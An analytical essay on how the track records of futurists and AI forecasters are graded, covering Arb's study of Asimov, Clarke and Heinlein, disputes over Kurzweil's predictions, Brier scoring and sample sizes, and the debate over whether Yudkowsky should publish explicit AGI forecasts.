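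He asked a small firm, Arb Research, to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They are famous because of their stories, so choosing them does not select for accuracy. Arb ignored the stories and searched 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. It found predictions with pattern-matching software and by reading, and contractors helped score hundreds of them. The project took about eight weeks. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a "prescient" prediction with no trend to go on. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

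| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, all | Hit rate, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's really bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in preparation, and that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky concluded that the three together did about as well as a thoughtful person would at anything they tried. He argued that forecasts about AI still deserve serious attention even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

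The hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses. If these count as failures, Asimov's rate falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%.

The difficulty ratings are also puzzling, because Asimov's difficult predictions came true more often than his other ones (48% against 42%), and so did Clarke's (58% against 45%). If the ratings measured how unlikely each prediction looked when it was made, the difficult ones should have failed more often. The numbers are small, so this may be chance. But the scorers knew the outcomes, and they may have been reluctant to call a failed prediction "prescient". Hindsight cannot have decided every rating, since they rated 16 of Heinlein's misses as difficult. Karnofsky disagreed with the rating of Clarke's 1964 prediction that people would one day run their businesses from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. Arb lowered it from 4 to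 3, but Karnofsky thought the prediction was more impressive than any of Clarke's remaining 4s.

### Kurzweil's grades

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades. In early 2010 a blogger suggested that seven of its predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil's reply appears in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a critical IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009. He rated 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together these make up 94%. He rated three others partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) extended the count to 147 predictions and claimed success on 127 of them, or 86%.

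Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to be judged by people with less of a stake in the result. He split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results, and *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* describes the procedure. Nine volunteers, each working through the statements in a different random order, made 531 assessments. Armstrong told them to allow Kurzweil two extra years, to give him no benefit of the doubt for ambiguous wording, and not to mark a prediction down for being obvious. He also told them to consider whether somebody who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

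These volunteers marked 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, had almost the same instructions but could choose which statements to grade. They graded more harshly, marking 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. They marked 12% true, 12% weakly true and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

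Dan Luu, a programmer who writes technical essays, got a much lower figure. He graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. Luu counted 4 of 59 predictions as correct (7%), or 7 of 62 (11%) with a few doubtful items included. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for roughly the first half of the 1997 book *Visions*, leaving out statements that something "may" happen because they cannot turn out false. Patrick Dixon did best among the futurists Luu could score, with 10%.

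| Grader | Predictions graded | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94%, including "essentially correct" |
| Kurzweil | 147, including those 108 | 86%, including "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42%, including "weakly true" |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30%, including "weakly true" |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24%, including "weakly true" |
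| Luu | 59, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% cover different sets of predictions. Kurzweil graded himself in 2010, so he could not include any prediction for 2019, while more than half of Luu's list is about 2019. It is fairer to compare Kurzweil's 94% with the volunteers' 42% and 30%, because all three figures cover one book's predictions for 2009. The New Atlantis reports that another outsider, Alex Knapp of *Forbes*, also found most of those predictions wrong. The outside graders therefore agree that Kurzweil greatly overrates his record, although they disagree about how bad it is.

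Karnofsky rates Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". He compares the predictions marked true or weakly true with those marked false or weakly false. The two groups are about equal for 2009, but for 2019 the false group is almost three times as large. Luu says this rounds up the weakly true predictions, which are false as written. Karnofsky adds that Kurzweil will look prescient but early if AI does transform this century, and far off if it does not. Karnofsky's verdict therefore depends partly on what he expects from AI, as the verdicts on Yudkowsky did.

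### One sentence, two verdicts

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would be using computer displays built into eyeglasses. He counts this as correct because some such displays existed and he had never claimed they would be common. Luu counts it as wrong because pilots were already wearing head-mounted displays in 1999. Both grades are possible because the prediction doesn't say how many people would use the displays. He was wrong unless a handful of users is enough, in which case the prediction was already true when he wrote it.

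Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use in 2019. Luu marks this false, pointing to the word "and". A commenter on Armstrong's post counted the same sentence as a success, despite the mistake about genetic algorithms, because people in 1999 would have dismissed it. A grader who split the sentence in two would record one hit and one miss. The half Kurzweil got right is far more important for judging him as a forecaster of AI, but neither Luu's rule nor the split reflects that.

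Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also inflate a forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong treated these as two statements. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on the passage even though its only bold claim had failed.

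Graders also disagree about how to score predictions that come true late. Kurzweil predicted that software for translating phone conversations would be in common use by 2009, and he defended this by pointing to smartphone apps that came out at the end of that year. Luu, grading a similar prediction for the early 2000s, says the technology was basically hopeless in 2010. Kurzweil counts a prediction as "essentially correct" if it comes true a few years late, Armstrong allows a delay of two years, and Luu allows none. Luu therefore gives a prediction that comes true five years late the same mark as one that never comes true.

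Graders can also disagree about current facts. Kurzweil insisted in 2010 that many, if not most, new semiconductors were three-dimensional chips, as he had predicted. In response, IEEE Spectrum cited a 2008 market survey's forecast that such chips would have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015.

A single grader may not apply the same rule throughout. Luu accepts Kurzweil's prediction that people would be able to give their computers spoken commands because it was technically true in 2009, though he thinks it fails in spirit. But he rejects the prediction that computers would make their own art and music by 2019 for failing in spirit, even though he allows that it may be technically true. Two more hits would raise Kurzweil's score from 7% to 10%, so a few such decisions can noticeably change a score this low.

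Luu has similar complaints about Arb. One passage that Arb graded "unambiguously right" consists mostly of questions about how computers might affect professional sports. Luu would not have counted it as a prediction, since no outcome could have made it false.

### How far graders agree

In Armstrong's 2019 grading, graders marked each statement from 1 for true to 5 for false. The standard deviation of a statement's marks measures how much they disagreed. It would be 0 if all the graders agreed and 2 if half said true and half said false, and it averaged 0.97. All graders gave the same mark to only five of the 105 statements, and they marked all five false. Most of these were about convincing virtual reality.

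An older study shows that graders agree more when forecasts are clearly worded. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by that year. Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list independently in 2002. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the experts agreed closely on plain forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate.

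That figure depends on how Albright combined the marks. Experts could give 1 for a "truly remarkable" prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", and 4 or 5 for a failure. The scale therefore mixes how impressive a forecast was with whether it came true. A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. Suppose seven experts give a forecast a 2 and the eighth says "not yet". The average is 2.125, so the forecast fails, though seven of the eight experts think it came true. If four experts give it a 1 and four say "not yet", the average is exactly 2 and it passes.

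Luu raises a related objection to the 12% "true" figure for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, which is the share of all marks that were "true", not the share of predictions. He considers such a total meaningless because graders could skip statements. That is too strong, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement and leaving out the four who had skipped around made no difference. But he is right that marks and predictions are different things. The share of predictions that count as "true" depends on how each statement's marks are combined. If the marks are averaged, only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) round to "true". If the median mark has to be "true", 6 statements (6%) pass, and if "true" only has to be the most common mark, 14 (13%) pass.

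### Missing probabilities

Unlike most futurists, Kahn and Wiener gave some idea of how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000. He admits the sentence is unclear, but supports his reading with a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. This implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each innovation on the first list should have had a probability above 83%.

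Suppose they had given every item on the first list a 92% chance. With 45 of the 100 coming true, their Brier score would be 0.47, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have got by giving every item 50%. If they had given every item 45%, they would have been perfectly calibrated. The hit rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether a forecaster was overconfident.

Karnofsky deliberately did not ask Arb to estimate how confident the three writers it graded were. He thinks overconfidence is separate from the ability to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and that past futurists often had both. The distinction is sensible, but the two matter to different readers. Readers can learn something from a 45% hit rate on surprising predictions if they are deciding whether warnings about AI deserve any attention. But someone deciding whether to adopt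 a thinker's 90% probability of catastrophe needs to know how often that thinker's 90% predictions come true, which a hit rate doesn't measure.

Karnofsky expects forecasts about advanced AI to do better than the old futurists' predictions because today's forecasters weigh evidence at length, train themselves in calibration and state probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is no better than the understanding behind it. His example is a long report on when AI will transform the world, whose model puts the chance of this happening by 2100 between 34% and 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. He thinks the report's estimate of that crucial quantity has no basis. Both men are speculating here, since the predictions in Arb's study didn't include probabilities and the study therefore can't show how much stating them helps.

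### Difficulty and baselines

Hit rates also depend on what people choose to predict. Suppose one writer makes 80 easy predictions and 20 hard ones, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Another makes 20 easy predictions and 80 hard ones, and gets 95% and 20% right. The second writer is better at both kinds, but has a hit rate of 35% against the first writer's 74%.

Luu gave his highest score, 100%, to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's wild claims. Luu says this approach will never foresee a big change until the change is already very likely. Defenders of Kurzweil argue that bold predictions deserve extra credit, but Luu answers that the correct ones he found were mostly dull, such as that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, already spreading in 1999, would be in wide use by 2019. If he is right, correcting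 for difficulty would still leave Kurzweil with a poor score on this list.

Many predictions may also rest on a single assumption, as Yudkowsky's two early dates did. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that a person could make 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and almost all of them would come true or fail together. A hit rate also leaves out developments that a person failed to predict. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* considered the failure to foresee home computers, the web or the fall of the Soviet Union worse than predicting more of something than actually happened.

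A baseline would be most useful for judging how difficult the predictions were. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled experts in 1967 on how likely Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations were, so it is hard to know how surprising the successes were. Armstrong argues that even 30% accuracy is much better than chance, because most random statements about the future turn out false. Beating chance is a low bar, though, since an informed reader in 1999 could have done it too.

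Readers of Armstrong's posts suggested two substitutes. One proposed grading, as a control group, the predictions in a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. McMoneagle predicted, for instance, that an average computer would have 128 megabytes of memory in 2008. Another reader had noted in the margins of Kurzweil's book, when it was new, which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy. Such notes would show whether Kurzweil knew more than an interested teenager, though the comparison would favor the teenager, because agreeing with a listed prediction is easier than thinking of it.

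### Which safeguards the studies used

Taking every prediction from a source keeps graders from choosing convenient examples. Albright's panel graded all 100 predictions on the list, and Armstrong covered all of one book's predictions for 2009. Arb took every prediction it could find in a third of the non-fiction by the writers it studied. Luu read Kaku's book in order from the beginning, which also guards against this, but for Kurzweil he relied on predictions that Wikipedia's editors had already selected.

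Albright and Armstrong also used several graders, which exposes disagreements that a lone grader like Luu cannot see. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of a mistake they spotted. Errors do get through in this kind of work. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) reported that a spreadsheet mistake was responsible for the well-known finding that AI experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

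Armstrong's volunteers and Luu knew whose predictions they were marking. Luu left three items ungraded because Kurzweil's accuracy was so low that Luu did not care to look them up. Researchers could hide the author by mixing single sentences from several books, although a grader might recognize a famous one. Only Arb rated difficulty separately from accuracy, and none of these studies had a baseline from the time of the predictions.

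Hiding the outcome from graders is harder than hiding the author, because a human grader in 2020 already knows what 2019 was like. A language model could make it practical to extract and grade predictions from a writer's whole work, but a current model has the same problem, since its training text describes what happened. A model trained only on text written before the outcome would avoid this problem. It could list a writer's predictions, interpret each one and estimate how likely it seemed at the time, and people could then check what happened.

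## The case for explicit forecasts and the reasons for declining to give them

Many disputes over old predictions arise because the writer left out details, such as a deadline or how many people would use a device. People who make claims about AI today can still add those details, and some critics think they should get no credit for foresight until they do.

Jotto999, the forum user whose criticism of Yudkowsky overlapped with Garfinkel's, made the case for explicit forecasts in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Jotto999 imagines a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can predict when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argues that people who want a forecaster's prestige must record their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that others will agree on whether the event happened,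 attach probabilities or other numbers, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

Jotto999's main target was Yudkowsky, who had mocked Metaculus forecasters for changing their minds too slowly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, but had not published forecasts that anyone could compare with theirs. Yudkowsky had also written that he came off better than Hanson in their 2008 debate, which Jotto999 called an opinion formed after the fact. The post at first said that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record, but Jotto999 changed the word to "implied" when a reader objected that none of the quotations contained such a claim. Christiano thought the charge was fair in substance. In his reading, Yudkowsky had said many times that he predicted better than other people, and had treated this as a reason to dismiss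 their arguments.

### Recording the forecast in advance

People misremember what they once expected. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had for events they thought had happened, and lower ones for events they thought had not. Psychologists have since found this hindsight bias in many other settings. The students had no reputation at stake, so a commentator whose standing depends on having been right may well do worse.

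Other people's memories of what a commentator said are also unreliable evidence. One reader of Jotto999's post recalled a party in March 2005 at which Yudkowsky said that a computer's victory over Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. The reader counted this as a successful prediction because AI began advancing much faster around the time the program AlphaGo beat top players. But the reader first wrote the remark down 17 years after the party, and not word for word. Guests would have had less reason to remember a prediction that failed. Jotto999 also asked how anyone could score the degree to which Go had been "a sign of real progress".

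Published essays are a better record than memories, although even an essay can change, as Yudkowsky's essay on nanotechnology did. In one sense the predictions on Garfinkel's list meet the first requirement, because Yudkowsky wrote them down before the outcome, but his readers decided what they meant only afterwards. To prevent this, a forecaster has to record the rule for judging whether the prediction came true along with the prediction itself.

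### Agreeing on what happened

Jotto999 had heard several people say that a forecast of AGI needs no careful definition because everyone will know when it arrives. He replies that they are picturing one dramatic version of the event and overestimating how well words can distinguish it from others. Even Metaculus' question about AGI, which its writers had tried to make precise, had ambiguities that could have made it impossible to resolve. The forecaster Matthew Barnett proposed fixes. One was a test that the machine would need to pass only once, a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio in which judges would ask difficult questions designed to expose it.

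Christiano expected people to argue over AGI forecasts anyway. He thought that at best the forecasts would be ambiguous by a few years, and that at worst people would completely reinterpret them. He could easily imagine somebody arguing in 2022 that AGI already existed. He preferred to forecast a "technological singularity", and when asked for a date he sometimes defined it, half jokingly, as humanity capturing more than 1% of the sun's energy. He reasoned that once AI transforms technology, the most ambitious milestones will follow within months of each other, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster picks. But if progress is slower than he expects, the milestones could be decades apart, and whose forecast was right would depend on the milestone chosen.

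Precise criteria can also miss the point of a prediction. One participant imagined someone predicting in 1970 that future progress would come more from computers than from rockets. That person was clearly right, but it is hard to write a test for the claim even now. Jotto999 suggested using a basket of questions about different aspects of the subject. In 1970 these might have covered the price of a calculation, the number of computers in homes and the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit. A forecaster with a sound general view should do well on most of them, even if a technicality decides one or two.

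### Numbers in place of words

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, describes how he discovered that people read words for probability differently. A 1951 intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who read the estimate had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

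Misunderstandings of this size do far more damage than imprecision. If a writer correctly puts an event at 80% and a reader takes the words to mean 20%, the reader's expected Brier score is worse by (0.8 − 0.2)², or 0.36. Rounding a correct probability to the nearest 10% changes it by at most five percentage points, which worsens the expected score by at most 0.0025.

Precision still has some value. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament to coarser scales, like those intelligence agencies use, and rescored them. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Forecasters in that tournament had plenty of practice and regular feedback, so the result doesn't show that the exact figure in an estimate of extinction risk is informative.

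Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee who defended Yudkowsky at length against Jotto999, agreed that numbers would have helped. He wished everyone in the old debates had stated more of them, even as rough guesses, because "unlikely" might mean 30%, 5% or 0.1%. If the unlikely event happens, the logarithmic scores for these probabilities are −1.2, −3.0 and −6.9. A grader who has to guess which probability the writer meant could therefore treat the same sentence as a small error or a large one.

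Yudkowsky's own statement about AGI is similarly imprecise. He wrote that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution whose median "seems to fall well before 2050". Medians of 2030 and 2042 would both fit that description, as would many different levels of confidence around either date.

In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo argued that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, a grant-maker working on AI would rarely reverse a decision because of it, since the other uncertainties are so large. Shah replied with the example of work to prevent extinction from pandemics, which matters in only one case in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, but in half of all cases if that chance is 50%. Even with less extreme numbers, the difference is large. Lowering an estimate of the risk from 90% to 45% raises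 the estimated chance of survival from 10% to 55%, which makes everything that depends on survival 5.5 times as valuable. Ngo's argument works better for decisions within AI safety, where people who put the risk at 45% and people who put it at 90% would often fund the same research.

### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose two people forecast a series of events that each have a true chance of 70%. One always answers 0.7 and the other always answers 0.9. When an event happens, the overconfident forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.08. When it doesn't, that score is worse by 0.32. On average the overconfident forecaster is worse by

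0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04.

Luck easily hides a gap this small. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.183 on a single question, so the average over n questions has a standard error of 0.183/√n. Researchers often require a gap of two standard errors before they attribute it to more than luck. The expected gap equals two standard errors at 84 questions, but the observed gap would still be smaller than that in about half of all sets of 84 questions.

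With fewer questions, the worse forecaster often looks better. The overconfident forecaster wins any single question 70% of the time. After ten questions, they are still ahead 15% of the time and tied another 23%. The number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart rises steeply as they become more similar.

| Overconfident answer (true chance 0.7) | Average gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
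|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 84 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 336 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 1,344 |

These figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI usually aren't. If progress speeds up, many forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain date will come true together. If any two outcomes have a correlation of just 0.1, 84 questions carry only as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more questions can't raise that number above ten. Forecasters can partly avoid this by answering questions on several subjects and over several years, but then the record is no longer only about AI.

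Few people have a record of the required size. One commenter reported that only 601 Metaculus users had more than 1,000 points, and that a user with exactly 1,000 had forecast on just six questions. The commenter thought that anyone who wanted to show superior skill should win a tournament with prize money and many entrants. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by citing what he called shards of a track record, including Yudkowsky's purchase of stocks on March 23, 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. The reader knew of no other attempt by Yudkowsky to time the market. A single success is impressive, but it could have been luck, and an admirer is more likely to hear about a well-timed purchase than a badly timed one.

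A later reviewer of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* agreed with its main point but thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky, because few people in his community have a substantial forecasting record. If almost nobody meets the four requirements, they give readers a reason to distrust boasts but don't help them decide which of two prominent thinkers to believe.

### Did Yudkowsky predict the Metaculus update?

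One argument under the post was about a remark Yudkowsky made after the Metaculus median for AGI's arrival moved about five years earlier in April 2022. He commented on April 18 that the evidence behind the change had not shifted his own view at all. He complained about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether a forecast of the Metaculus estimate three years later would be saner than the current estimate. He commented again on May 12 because the median had moved earlier by about the same amount again.

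Jotto999 criticized Yudkowsky for using both comments to attack people who publish scored forecasts when he does not publish any himself. Yudkowsky answered that his first comment had implicitly predicted another update within three years. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one", and faulted Jotto999 for not mentioning it. The first comment left out much of the information needed to score it as a forecast.

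| Detail | What the remark established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Question | It concerned AGI forecasts on Metaculus | Metaculus had one question on "weakly general" AI and another with a higher bar |
| Direction | Earlier, by implication | Whether a later date would have counted against him |
| Distance | Nothing | Any change at all, or another five years |
| Deadline | Three years, so April 2025 | At any time before then, or on that day |
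| Probability | Nothing | Anything from a little over 50% to near certainty |

If Yudkowsky's prediction required only another five-year move towards an earlier date at any time before April 2025, he was right within a month. How much credit he deserves depends on how surprising this was. One commenter thought that most Metaculus users would have predicted it too. To make the point, the commenter gave an 80% chance that the median on the general AI question would move five years earlier at some time in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both moves soon happened. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022 and July 2043 in September, and it later moved back to March 2038.

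Such predictions can easily come true by chance. Suppose the median moves at random, with no tendency in either direction, and its change over a year has a standard deviation of ten years. That is reasonable for a number that moved by seven years in about two months. The chance that the median will be at least five years earlier at some time in the next three years is then 77%, and the chance that it will be at least five years earlier on the final day is about 39%. If Yudkowsky's view made the move certain, a success would favour his view over random movement by 1.3 to 1 on the first, looser reading and by 2.6 to 1 on the second, stricter one. Neither ratio is large, and he did not say in the remark which reading he intended.

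In July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions on AGI gave median dates of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the more demanding question. The second date was less than four years earlier than the July 2022 median, but almost eleven years earlier than the September 2022 median. A grader who chose between these starting points after the event could make the forecasters look fairly stable or badly mistaken. On the weaker question, one forecaster recalled that the median was 2042 before the news of May 2022, so it has moved about 14 years earlier. Both medians have moved in the direction Yudkowsky implied, which is some evidence that Metaculus forecasters were too slow to expect AGI soon.

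The forecasters' move from 2043 to 2032 is weaker evidence that Yudkowsky was right about AGI itself. Jotto999 pointed out that the forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, which a change in the forecasters' opinion doesn't settle. If AGI arrives in 2045, they will have moved the wrong way.

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that good reasoners should not change their minds in a predictable direction. Someone who expects to become more confident next year should already be more confident today. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to hold later. But this rule applies to probabilities, and even a forecaster who reasons perfectly can expect their median date to move in a particular direction.

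Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive in 2030 and a 60% chance that it will arrive in 2060, and will learn next year which is right. The median today is 2060. Next year it will either stay there or fall to 2030, so any change will predictably be downward. The forecaster's probability for 2030 still obeys the rule, because it has a 40% chance of rising to 100% and a 60% chance of falling to 0%, which averages 40%. To show that Metaculus forecasters were reasoning badly, Yudkowsky would have needed to track their probabilities for fixed dates over many updates.

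The forecasters also had a reason for their update that had little to do with AI progress in general. In May 2022 the AI company DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that did many different tasks. One participant thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved sooner, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. A forecaster answered that the question on weakly general AI required one system that could handle both language tasks and games, as Gato did, and that the main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to build it. Gato removed that doubt, and the forecaster changed their prediction from 2034 to 2026. Both could be right, because researchers had shown that such a system was possible but not that anyone wanted to build it.

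Participants also disagreed about whether a remark like Yudkowsky's should count. One noted that if the median had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, or, more probably, everyone would have forgotten the comment. Bensinger did not think Yudkowsky deserved public credit for a forecast he had not clearly stated. He still adjusted slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, because Yudkowsky had put his median "well before 2050" in December 2021, before a Metaculus median moved from 2052 to 2035. The December statement is a better example than the April comment because it at least gives a direction and a limit. Yudkowsky could have avoided the argument by giving a forecast in one sentence, for instance that there was a 90% chance that the median on a named question would be at least five years earlier on April 18, 2025.

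### Reasons for declining

In a passage that Jotto999 quotes, Yudkowsky explained that he avoids explicit forecasts because he considers naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and fears that the probabilities he put into words would be stupider than his intuitions. Bensinger added that it is hard to turn a vague sense of what is likely into numbers without letting the wording of the question distort them. Jotto999 answered that practice improves people's stated probabilities, as Tetlock found, and that nobody can know whether an intuition is any good without testing it.

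Yudkowsky may be right about himself, since people can often act well on hunches they can't quantify. But his readers see only his sentences about humanity's near-certain death, and he also has to translate his intuition to write those. Readers who adopt his conclusions need to know how accurate those statements are.

Bensinger's related reason was that he and Yudkowsky were fairly sure they did not know how to predict the next narrow advances in AI, so he expected to learn little from seeing either of them try. He said he would change his mind if somebody else predicted such advances very well for years. Yudkowsky's uncertainty is a good reason for him to give wide ranges, but a poor reason to give no forecasts. A forecaster who knows little can still be well calibrated by giving suitably wide ranges, and Jotto999 never asked for narrow ones.

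Yudkowsky also worries that dates for AGI harm people's mental health, including his own. Jotto999 found this hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's habit of telling people that they are doomed. The worry applies to dates for the end of the world, but hardly to forecasts of whether an AI will pass some exam next year. Forecasters who fear the effect of their numbers could give them to a trusted third party to publish once the questions are settled. This would allow scoring without alarming anyone, but it would not help people who have to decide now whom to trust.

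Another participant thought that public dates would damage Yudkowsky's cause. He would get no credit for being right, because everyone would be dead, but if he were wrong, critics who never make predictions would use his to portray him as a crank, and people would stop listening shortly before AGI does arrive. A reader replied that, by the same argument, Yudkowsky should never have warned about AI in the first place. The danger is real, since Garfinkel used a failed date from Yudkowsky's youth against him, but that date came without a probability. If Yudkowsky had published a 30% chance of nanotechnology by 2010, its failure to arrive would have been very weak evidence against him.

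Some participants objected to Metaculus. They had heard that it penalized users who did not keep updating their forecasts, and that it sometimes gave people points for taking part, whichever way they bet. One forecaster, who had answered 1,114 questions and never updated most of the answers, proposed comparing each forecast with the community's forecast at the same moment, so that failing to update it later would not affect the score. People who dislike every platform can publish a dated list of forecasts on their own website and let someone else score them.

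Forecasting also takes time. Metaculus has thousands of questions, each with long background and criteria sections, and one commenter said that the most active users burn out. Another suggested that people who want Yudkowsky's forecasts should offer to pay for them. Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky was the one claiming to be more accurate, on the subject he considers the most important of the era, and that Yudkowsky already follows the news about it. But the commenter who mentioned the user with six forecasts thought that making six would take less than an hour. At that pace, a modest record of 84 forecasts would take less than 14 hours, if the forecaster never updated them.

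The most serious reason for declining is that scored questions may miss what matters. A participant quoted Elizabeth van Nostrand as saying that precise forecasting works for only a small subset of problems, often not the most important ones, and that people can have valuable ideas without being good at it. For example, someone may know that a stock is overpriced but not when its price will fall. She also said that precise forecasts are much harder to fake than other predictions, and that people who make vague predictions and take credit for whatever happens haven't earned it.

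Bensinger guessed that a hundred forecasts of AI benchmark results from each leading figure would supply 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well that person reasons about AGI. The rest would come from the person's arguments and from how well their general view fits what everyone already knows. It seemed to him that Jotto999 treated such forecasts as 90% to 100% of the evidence. He argued that people who insist on using only predictions recorded in advance throw away a lifetime of knowledge.

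A theory's fit with known facts is evidence for it, whether or not anyone wrote the theory down beforehand. But someone has to judge the fit, and people who know the facts can adjust a loose theory until it seems to have implied them. Two informed readers of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson judged the fit carefully and came to opposite conclusions. Explicit forecasts may supply only a small part of the evidence about a thinker, but people with opposite views of AI can agree on what that part shows.

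Jotto999 argues that forecasters with good calibration over three years should at least have a better chance of forecasting well over 30 than those who have never shown any calibration. Jotto999 did not claim that accuracy on three-year questions proves accuracy on 30-year ones. Whether the argument holds depends on how far short-range skill carries over, but it does answer the suggestion that long-range thinkers have no reason to try short-range questions.

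Bensinger also disputed how much Yudkowsky had claimed. He said a physicist might reasonably think Metaculus was wrong about one physics question without claiming to forecast better in general. Another participant took this position about himself. He thought his AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he did not claim a better track record, because the AGI questions had not resolved and he expected to do worse on most other subjects. He added that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. This view is consistent, but anyone who holds it concedes Jotto999's point that they can offer outsiders only arguments, and no track record, until the questions resolve.

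### Unscored praise and unscored blame

When Garfinkel published his criticism of Yudkowsky a few weeks later, Jotto999 shared it approvingly on Twitter. Bensinger called this a double standard. When Yudkowsky claimed successes for himself, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, Jotto999 had said that only scored forecasts make a track record, but Jotto999 was now promoting a list of failures that were also unscored. Bensinger also found the narrow definition odd. Linus Pauling won fame for his chemistry and later made bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, and most people would count both as part of his record, although neither involved a probability.

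Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's list was not a forecasting track record either, but argued that when people without a scored record suggest they have been anticipating events well, critics may fairly point to their statements that seem wrong. Otherwise nobody could question any pundit, since almost none of them can be scored. Another participant noted that Garfinkel had never called the record "bad", only "mixed". Bensinger said he was happy to agree that it was mixed, provided both sides took the word to mean that it contained failures as well as successes.

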